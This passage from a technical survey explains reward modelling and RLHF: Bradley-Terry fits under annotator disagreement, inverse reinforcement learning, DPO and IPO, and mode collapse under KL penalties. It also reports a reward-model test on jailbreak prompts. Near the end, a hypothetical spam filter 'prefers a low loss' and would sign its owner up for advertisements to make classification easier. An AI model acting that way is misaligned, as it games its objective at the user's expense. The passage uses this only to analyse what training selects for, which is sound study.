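P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed utility levels. Both train on log loss, as before.

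In a synthetic test, each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility was a if a was below 0.8. Above 0.8, its utility was either 2a or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable, so the average utility was a for every option. But the Borda count fell from 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it, and the ordinary fit followed the Borda count closely. The distributional models correctly showed a wide spread of utilities above 0.8.

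The next experiment trained reward models on a public data set in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which standard applied to which comparison. The models were then tested on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The test measured how often each model gave a harmful response a higher reward than a safe one. The "cautious" models score each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

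| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

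The distributional models also detected the mixture. In the version with a mean and spread, the visible text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in utility when all the labels concerned helpfulness and 77 per cent when they all concerned harmlessness, but only 53 per cent when the data combined both kinds of label.

The protection against jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring, since without it both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. Caution suits this case because a response that some annotators consider harmful is probably best avoided. It would not help the students who need grants, because information that a minority values highly and the majority slightly dislikes has a low bottom percentile. A cautious score would make the chatbot mention that information even less. The results concern only reward models, and a chatbot trained on one might behave differently.

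### Near-duplicate answers

Another problem, the one in the red and blue bus example, arises when annotators choose among more than two responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers three responses, two of which are nearly identical. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer the content of those two and divide evenly between them, while 40 per cent prefer the third. The three responses then get 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the choices. A softmax fit gives the third response a reward log(4/3), or 0.29, higher than each of the others, although most annotators like it less. If the annotators had compared it with only one of the others, the fit would have given it a reward 0.41 lower than that response's.

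To test this on a real reward model, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. One training set had 800 questions, each with one answer from each model. A second had 800 questions, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both sets, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time.

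The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. The one trained on sets of four was right less than half the time, worse than guessing, because it tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher reward. In those sets, the 70 per cent of choices that went to informative answers were divided among three of them, so each received about 23 per cent, while the concise answer received 30 per cent. The experiment shows that the error can occur in a neural network, but it used one main prompt and no human annotators.

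This problem is worse when the language model already generates popular answers more often, because annotators then see many near-copies of them. Suppose the model generates the more popular kind of answer 80 per cent of the time. When annotators choose between two answers, the fitted reward function ranks that kind first if more than half of them prefer it, but when they choose from four, more than 66 per cent must prefer it, by Xu and colleagues' formula.

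Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a larger set into several pairs, though they warn that this may also have flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, would overstate the preference for the concise answer in their experiment. Each vote for the concise answer would count as three wins over informative answers, but each vote for an informative answer would count as only one win over the concise answer, so the concise answer would win 56 per cent of its pairs. Asking annotators to rank all four answers and using every pair in the ranking would restore the correct 30 per cent.

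Methods that treat the logarithm of an output's probability as its reward can favour the less popular idea even when people compare only two outputs at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible phrasings, to another, which has 100. Such a method makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second, so the first idea appears only 13 per cent of the time (15 times in 115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because they have more possible phrasings.

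### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from everything a person does in a series of situations, rather than from survey answers. This provides more data, but some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour.

Suppose a commuter discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. One reward function ignores cafés, and another is the same except that it adds 9 for entering a café and subtracts 10 for leaving it on the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. Both reward functions rank every policy in the same order. This kind of change is called potential shaping. Similarly, if a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, buying tickets is equally consistent with either a reward of 1 for playing or a reward of 10 for winning.

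*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two kinds of change and a positive scale factor. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But if a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 used the second reward function, leaving the café would subtract only 5, so each visit would seem to add 4. If the lottery's odds improved, someone who liked winning would buy more tickets, while someone who liked playing would not.

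### Any reward fits any behaviour

These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred without that knowledge. They use the term "planner" for the unknown function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour.

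An obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person ignores rewards, and every reward is zero.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and whatever they do has a reward of 1, while everything else has 0.
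- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever they do has a reward of −1, while everything else has 0.

Any correct explanation can generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that description, so simplicity can't rule it out.

Favouring the simplest explanation of someone's choices can't settle the direction of their preferences. Someone who wants good food and usually chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants bad food and usually fails to get it, and the two explanations are nearly the same length. In the Bradley-Terry model, likewise, reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Developers avoid the reversed solution by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people choose what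 they like more often than what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and developers can't infer it from observed behaviour.

More observations don't remove the problem, because the argument assumes that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. The argument is less conclusive about whether simplicity favours the absurd explanations. It does so only if sensible accounts of human motives are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, because a sensible account must specify hundreds of biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. The result also doesn't rule out inferring what people want with the help of modest assumptions. People regularly agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

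### Wrong models of human choice

Most methods assume that people choose optimally, that they choose by softmax over the long-run values of actions, or that they follow the MaxEnt policy. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong each assumption can be before the inferred reward is misleading.

The softmax model tolerates the most error. If a person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best action most often, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, even if the person's other probabilities don't follow the softmax formula. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the person does choose by softmax, though perhaps with a different β from the one the model assumes. For example, someone whose true utilities for three options are 2, 1 and 0 might choose them 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time because the worst one has bright packaging. The fitted reward correctly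 ranks the first option highest but puts the third above the second, so a system using it would choose the worst option whenever the first was unavailable.

The MaxEnt model ranks all policies correctly only if the sole error is in the weight on entropy. It can still give the right optimal policies under some other errors, though Skalse and Abate consider it less robust than the softmax model. The optimality model tolerates no error. None of the three guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities of moving between states. This is a serious practical problem because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

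These guarantees require an exact match, so they don't show whether a small error in the model does much harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three models is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour.

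This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between A and B. An observer using the softmax model infers that A is slightly better if the person picks it 50.1 per cent of the time, and that B is slightly better if the observed share is 49.9 per cent. The distance ignores the scale of the rewards, so these two inferences are as far apart as possible. The mistake would matter little if the observer could take the small gap to mean that the options are nearly equal, but it might instead mean that the person has strong preferences and a low β. The theorems describe the worst case, and an observer who can rule out most reward functions in advance may do better.

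### When a correct ranking is enough

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can accept that the gaps between its rewards are unreliable and argue that only the ranking of responses matters. For example, a system that generates ten responses and shows the one with the highest reward would show the same response after any change to the rewards that kept their order.

The fitted reward function is guaranteed to order responses correctly in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility, the fit ranks responses by average utility under mild conditions. The noise can be normal or uniform, so it need not be Gumbel. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the simulated annotators had two conflicting tastes, but the reward model trained on pairs still almost always gave GPT-4's answers the higher reward,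 as most of the annotators would have wanted.

The condition on the noise fails when people disagree much more about some responses than about others, as they do about Pell Grants. Even when the fitted rewards rank responses correctly, a developer who averages them can choose the worse chatbot. Suppose three responses have true utilities of 10, 9 and 0 but fitted rewards of 10, 1 and 0. One chatbot always gives the second response, and another gives the first or the third with equal probability. The first chatbot has a higher average utility than the second (9 versus 5) but a lower average fitted reward (1 versus 5).

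RLHF maximises such an average minus the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, while a gap of 9 multiplies them by about 8,100. In the example, the correct gap between the first two responses is 1 but the fitted gap is 9, so the trained model would almost stop giving a response nearly as good as the best.

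## Training a policy on a fitted reward

Once developers have a fitted reward function, they use it to train the language model further. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward function scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(trained model from original model),

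where τ is the KL coefficient. (Many papers on language models call it β.) The original model has usually already learned from examples of good responses.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kinds of response for which the reward function is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

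### The tilted optimum

This is the free-energy objective with τ in place of 1/β, so the variational principle gives the best policy at once:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two responses are their original odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / τ).

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer with probability 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9, and this answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. With a coefficient of 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or 7.39, and the answer's probability rises to 0.45. With a coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.9996. The table also compares the value of the objective for three policies.

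| KL coefficient | Best probability of the answer | Value of the original model | Value of the best policy | Value of always giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.100 | 0.159 | −1.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.247 | −0.151 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.100 | 0.7698 | 0.7697 |

At a coefficient of 0.5, a model that always gave the best answer would score worse than one with no further training, because the penalty of 1.15 exceeds the gain of 0.9 in reward.

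As with any free-energy objective, a policy falls short of the best value by τ times its KL divergence from π\*. With τ = 0.5, the original model's divergence is 0.294, so its shortfall is 0.147. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes this training as matching a target distribution.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can't calculate π\* directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling responses, but it requires a separate reward network and a lot of computation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither the reward network nor sampling during training. It starts from the formula for π\* and solves it for the reward.

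Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z.

In the Bradley-Terry model, with annotators' β set to 1, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Substituting for both rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = τ log(π\*(A)/π₀(A)) + τ log Z − τ log(π\*(B)/π₀(B)) − τ log Z.

A and B answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and the two log Z terms cancel. The probability of the annotator's choice now depends only on the two models:

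P(A over B) = σ(τ log(π\*(A)/π₀(A)) − τ log(π\*(B)/π₀(B))).

The last step is to put the model in training, π, in place of π\* and apply log loss to the recorded choices:

loss = −log σ(τ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − τ log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Minimising this is ordinary classification. The quantity τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) acts as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it implicit.

If 73 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.995, the same gap as in the Bradley-Terry fit. Training then multiplies the model's original odds of A against B by the annotators' odds to the power 1/τ. This factor is 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 20,900 when τ is 0.1, although more than a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

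Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen response). Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the chosen one becomes more probable. Suppose the original model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, and training reduces these to 0.1 and 0.01. At a coefficient of 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 even though the chosen response is now half as likely. The probability taken from both goes to responses that nobody compared.

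Writing the reward as a log ratio doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy, and for any reward function, one such constant makes log Z zero for that prompt. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

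Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people don't choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, provided that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum. So DPO avoids the reward network but keeps the faults of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward, including the tendency to rank responses by Borda count when annotators disagree.

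### Unanimous choices

When every annotator prefers A to B, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the fitted rewards grows. Azar and colleagues point out that an infinite gap divided by any KL coefficient, however large, is still infinite, so the best policy never gives B. The KL penalty, which was meant to keep the model near the original, therefore has no effect here.

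Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a pair that only one annotator has compared is always unanimous. According to Azar and colleagues, this affects RLHF with a separate reward network less, because developers regularise the network and it underfits the data, which keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO lacks this accidental protection. Developers can still stop training early, but the result then depends on when they stop instead of on the coefficient.

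Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the function that converts choice probabilities into rewards. They consider a general objective,

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − τ × KL(trained model from original model),

where y comes from the trained model, y′ comes from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This makes raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent worth as much as raising one from 50 to 91 per cent.

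Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q, so the reward of a response is its average win rate and can't exceed 1. IPO can also train directly on recorded choices. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. Each comparison enters the loss twice, as a win with a target of 1/τ for h and, with the responses swapped, as a loss with a target of 0. The sum (h − 1/τ)² + h² is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), so the loss for one comparison reduces to

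(h − 1/(2τ))².

The DPO loss always falls as h grows, whereas the IPO loss rises once h passes the target. The table gives the best probability of A when A and B are the only responses and the original model produces each half the time.

| Annotators choosing A | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
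| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

IPO treats a preference rate of 99 per cent almost the same as one of 100 per cent, which is sensible for small samples. It also changes the model less at any given coefficient, so a developer who switches to IPO needs a smaller coefficient to get the same change.

The evidence for IPO in this paper comes only from problems with three or four actions and no language. When each pair of three actions was compared once and one action won both of its comparisons, DPO gave that action all the probability at every coefficient tested, while IPO stayed near the original policy when the coefficient was large. These results follow from the theory, but a result with four actions does not. Azar and colleagues report that DPO preferred an action that beats one rival 99 per cent of the time and loses to the other two, while IPO preferred an action that beats every rival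 75 per cent of the time. But if comparisons are spread evenly over the pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks actions by average win rate, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.69 for the second. DPO's exact optimum should therefore favour the second action too, so the reported difference probably comes from the sampling or the training.

### Three readings of the trained policy

A language model trained with RLHF can be seen as an agent that maximises reward, as the original model updated on evidence, or as an estimate of what annotators choose. Suppose the original model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and 75 per cent of annotators prefer A to B.

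| Policy | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 |
| Highest reward, no penalty | 1 |
| Update of the original model, τ = 1 | 0.43 |
| Update of the original model, τ = 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| Annotators' choice distribution | 0.75 |

On the first reading, the model chooses responses as actions, and the penalty is deducted from the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, object that an agent with only a reward to maximise would give only the highest-scoring response, even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration. Subtracting τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of each response restores variety, but the adjusted reward then depends on how often the model already gives that response. A utility function on responses doesn't depend on this frequency, so maximising it can't explain the randomness.

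Korbak and colleagues instead treat the original model as a prior and exp(r/τ) as the likelihood of some evidence. In the earlier example, the prior was 0.1, the likelihood ratio was 7.39 and the posterior was 0.45. This separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for reaching it. Reinforcement learning is one method, and filtering the original model's responses is another. If we always keep the answer with a reward of 1 and keep any other with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, that answer makes up 45 per cent of the responses we keep. Filtering requires no training, but it takes an average of 4.5 attempts to get each response we keep. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights can't be accessed.

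They also credit the divergence for RLHF's success because, in practice, reinforcement learning without the KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. These results support keeping the penalty, but they can't show that the trained model is really updating on evidence, since the agent with a KL cost and the Bayesian update have exactly the same best policy.

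The evidence is also artificial, because the developer chooses how strongly it counts by setting τ, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine the strength of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty as equivalent to taking the evidence as absolute truth, and a strong one as equivalent to a modest update. If a developer trains with τ = 0.5, then takes the result as the new reference and trains again on the same reward, the answer's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.45 and then to 0.86, the same result as training once with τ = 0.25. A Bayesian who counted the same evidence twice would be making a mistake, but the developer may want the stronger effect. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't yet explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion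 to the square root of the KL divergence.

For the third reading, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution p over responses and prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), which is Luce's rule with weights that sum to one. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when exp(r) is proportional to p, if the comparisons cover every pair. The reward r is then the logarithm of a probability distribution, plus a constant. In a test with simulated choices, p had two peaks of different widths along a line, and a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered its shape closely.

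If the reward is already a log probability, log p(y), we could train the language model to match p directly. But RLHF's optimum is proportional to π₀(y) p(y)^(1/τ), which equals p only if the original model π₀ is uniform and τ = 1. In the table, the original model lowers A's probability from 0.75 to 0.43 when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, the optimum exaggerates the three-to-one preference for A so much that B's probability is almost zero.

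Whether p is a good target depends on Luce's rule, under which p(y) is the probability that an annotator would pick y from all possible responses. Nobody can test this directly by showing an annotator every possible response, and the rule fails for near-duplicates. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions about annotators lead to badly adapted models, particularly when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

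### Separating the loss from the model of choice

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model of human choice. Zhou and colleagues argue that the algorithm doesn't depend on that model, so its success may not be evidence that people choose that way. They split DPO into three parts that a designer can vary separately: a proper loss that determines the penalty, another proper loss that scores the predicted choices, and a function that turns differences in value into choice probabilities.

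They require a penalty under which the result of one round of training is the best starting point for the next, whatever the new reward is. They show that any such penalty is the Bregman divergence of some proper loss. With squared error, the penalty is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Suppose two responses have original probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 0. At a coefficient of 1, the best probability of the first is 0.35, compared with 0.23 under the KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.1, the second response gets a probability of exactly zero, which no exponential tilt could produce. The unknown constant, which was log Z in DPO, still cancels in comparisons between two responses, so DPO's shortcut still works.

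The choice model becomes

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where u is the value of a response and F is an increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) at most 1. If the two probabilities sum to less than 1, the rest is the chance that the annotator declines to choose. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where F is the logistic function and nobody declines.

Zhou and colleagues' main result is that any valid pair of reward formula and loss fits any choice model in this family. The loss can be non-convex, and the framework covers popular additions to DPO such as margins and corrections for length. Engineers therefore don't have to justify a new loss by claiming that it describes human psychology. For the same reason, we can infer little from an algorithm's good performance about how annotators choose, or whether its reward gaps match the strength of their preferences.

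The choice model is more general than Bradley-Terry, but it still assumes, for example, that if annotators prefer both A and B to C and never decline those comparisons, they will not decline to choose between A and B. But someone could easily prefer either a poem or a recipe to gibberish and still refuse to say which of the two is better. The paper's only experiment is a toy, so it doesn't show which of the many permitted algorithms would work well on a large language model.

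### Loss of diversity

Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes language models' responses better but less varied. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives one response, or one kind of response, where many would do. Rafailov and colleagues present the KL penalty as a protection against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularised optimum gives every response a positive probability and concludes that it can't collapse. But a positive probability doesn't rule out collapse, because it can be extremely small. In the example with a coefficient of 0.1, the other responses had a total probability of 0.0004.

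GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. They calculate that with a KL coefficient of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. According to *ARMOR* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used this coefficient. When one response leads all others by a gap of this size, the optimal policy produces it almost every time.

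When two responses have equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the optimum keeps their original odds. If the original model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. Lowering the coefficient makes wrong answers less likely, but no coefficient changes this ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across several coefficients and random seeds ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already produced more often.

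### The optimum or the optimiser

In the version published in 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues state that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but their experiment with 1 and 2 doesn't establish this. By their own result, the optimum keeps the original odds between the two numbers, so a run that drops a number has moved away from the optimum unless the original model almost never produced that number. Most runs settled on 1 but at least a few settled on 2, even though every run started from the same model and its optimum favoured the same number, so something in the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

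One candidate explanation is the feedback loop described in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.9. Without a penalty, the slope of the average reward with respect to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.09 for the wrong answer. A's logit rises twice as fast as B's only because the model already gives A twice as often. The odds of A against B therefore grow, and at the next step A's logit rises more than twice as fast as B's. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that without the KL penalty, a model collapses to whichever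 valid strategies were most probable at the start.

On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and a developer has to tune it carefully. The proposed fix is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome. A then contributes 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1 to the average and B contributes 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1, so A loses its advantage. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) also aims to make outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards, but for outcomes that vary continuously.

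*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the limits of what the network can represent are another cause. As the coefficient falls towards zero, the optimum for rewards of 1 and 0 approaches the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. This filtered model keeps all the variety among correct answers, but a real network may be unable to match it.

Suppose the original model is right half the time, and the network can represent only two improvements. One keeps the original mix of correct answers but is wrong 5 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.49. The other always gives a single correct answer that the original model gave 5 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 3.00. The varied policy has the higher value only when the coefficient is above 0.02. At 0.001, its value is 0.950 and the single-answer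 policy's is 0.997. The filtered model would beat both at any coefficient below about 0.25, but the network can't represent it. Collapse to a single answer can therefore be the best available result even when the ideal optimum is varied. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the usual direction, with the trained model first, because minimising it tends to fit one peak of the target and ignore the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens only when the model is too inflexible to match the target, and that a flexible model reaches the same target in either direction. They consider language models flexible enough. If the limits described in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* are real, the older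 explanation, based on the direction of the divergence, becomes somewhat more plausible again.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that putting the original model first in the penalty leads to a different optimum, with probabilities proportional to π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for some number Λ above the highest reward, but this optimum can also concentrate on one response. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties, including both directions of KL and an entropy bonus, on a small task with many correct answers. The standard penalties either lowered accuracy or moved the model away from its original mix of correct answers. Training used exact averages over all the actions, so sampling noise can't explain these failures. The paper's own penalty, which aims to preserve the mix among correct answers, did better on both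 measures.

When rewards differ, there is much stronger reason to attribute the loss of variety to the optimum itself, because at small coefficients no algorithm could reach it and keep the variety. But training often stops well before reaching the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, using a reward network. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and MARA is the paper's own method. The second reward network was not used in training.

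| Model | Score from a second reward network | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, trained model first in the penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, original model first in the penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

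Ordinary training reduced the variety of meaning by about an eighth but increased the variety of wording. The number of distinct kinds changed by much less than the margin of error of about 0.25. These results are far from collapse. At a coefficient of 0.1, the largest in the experiment with 1 and 2, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by 22,000. If the coefficient here was similar, the models stopped well short of their optimum, and their behaviour depended on the path of training as well as the target.

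MARA changes the rewards so that all responses above a reward threshold are equally probable at the optimum. It picks a response above the threshold that the original model often gives, then raises the rewards of the rarer responses above the threshold to make up for their lower probability. If the original model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another and the coefficient is 0.1, the rarer answer gets an extra 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. On the open-ended requests, MARA did better than GRPO and RLOO on every measure in the table except variety of meaning.

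That exception may reflect the paraphrase problem. MARA's target makes every good response equally probable, so an idea with more acceptable phrasings gets more total probability, regardless of how the original model divided its responses between ideas.

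## What the training loss says about the trained system's preferences

Developers choose the loss or reward that trains a network, but their choice doesn't by itself show what the network prefers. Training a network to minimise a loss L doesn't establish that it prefers outcomes with low L, because the average loss ranks weight settings rather than outcomes.

Suppose two spam filters give identical probabilities for every message in the training data. One only calculates a probability from the words in each message. The other prefers a low loss and would, if it could, sign its owner up for obvious advertisements, which are easy to classify. Both have the same average loss on the training data, because that mail is already recorded and neither filter can change it. If training produces one filter rather than the other, something besides the loss must explain why.

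### Boltzmann distributions over weights

One way to describe what training favours is to treat the trained network as a random draw from the Gibbs posterior. This distribution gives each weight setting w the probability

P(w) = prior(w) × exp(−β × total loss(w)) / Z,

where the total loss is the sum over all the training examples. The prior is a distribution over weights before any data arrive, such as the random numbers from which training starts. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) explains that this is the only distribution that minimises the average loss plus a KL penalty for departing from the prior. The variational principle therefore applies again, with weight settings as the options. If the loss is log loss and β is 1, exp(−total loss) is the probability that the network gave to the correct labels, and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary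 Bayesian posterior.

Settings C and D of the spam filter had total log losses of 1.0 and 2.2 on ten messages. At β = 1, if their prior probabilities are equal, C is 3.4 times as probable as D. If D's prior probability is 10 times C's, D remains about three times as probable as C, despite its higher loss.

The shape of the loss near its minimum also affects the probability. Suppose two networks have the same lowest loss, but the loss rises as w² around the first and as w⁴ around the second, where w is how far a weight has moved. To stay within 0.0001 of the minimum, the weight can move by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. The low-loss region around the second network is ten times as wide, so it gets more of the probability.

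Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures this with a learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 for the first valley and 1/4 for the second. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected excess loss on new data is λ/n after n examples, so 1,000 examples would give 0.0005 for the first valley and 0.00025 for the second. In this theory, learning favours solutions with a smaller λ, which are "simpler" in that sense but need not have fewer weights.

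### How closely training follows the Gibbs posterior

*Math for AI safety* also notes that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data. One version of gradient descent does sample from the Gibbs posterior, by adding independent Gaussian noise to every step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the distribution it settles into. Ordinary SGD has no added noise, but the randomness of its batches can have a similar effect.

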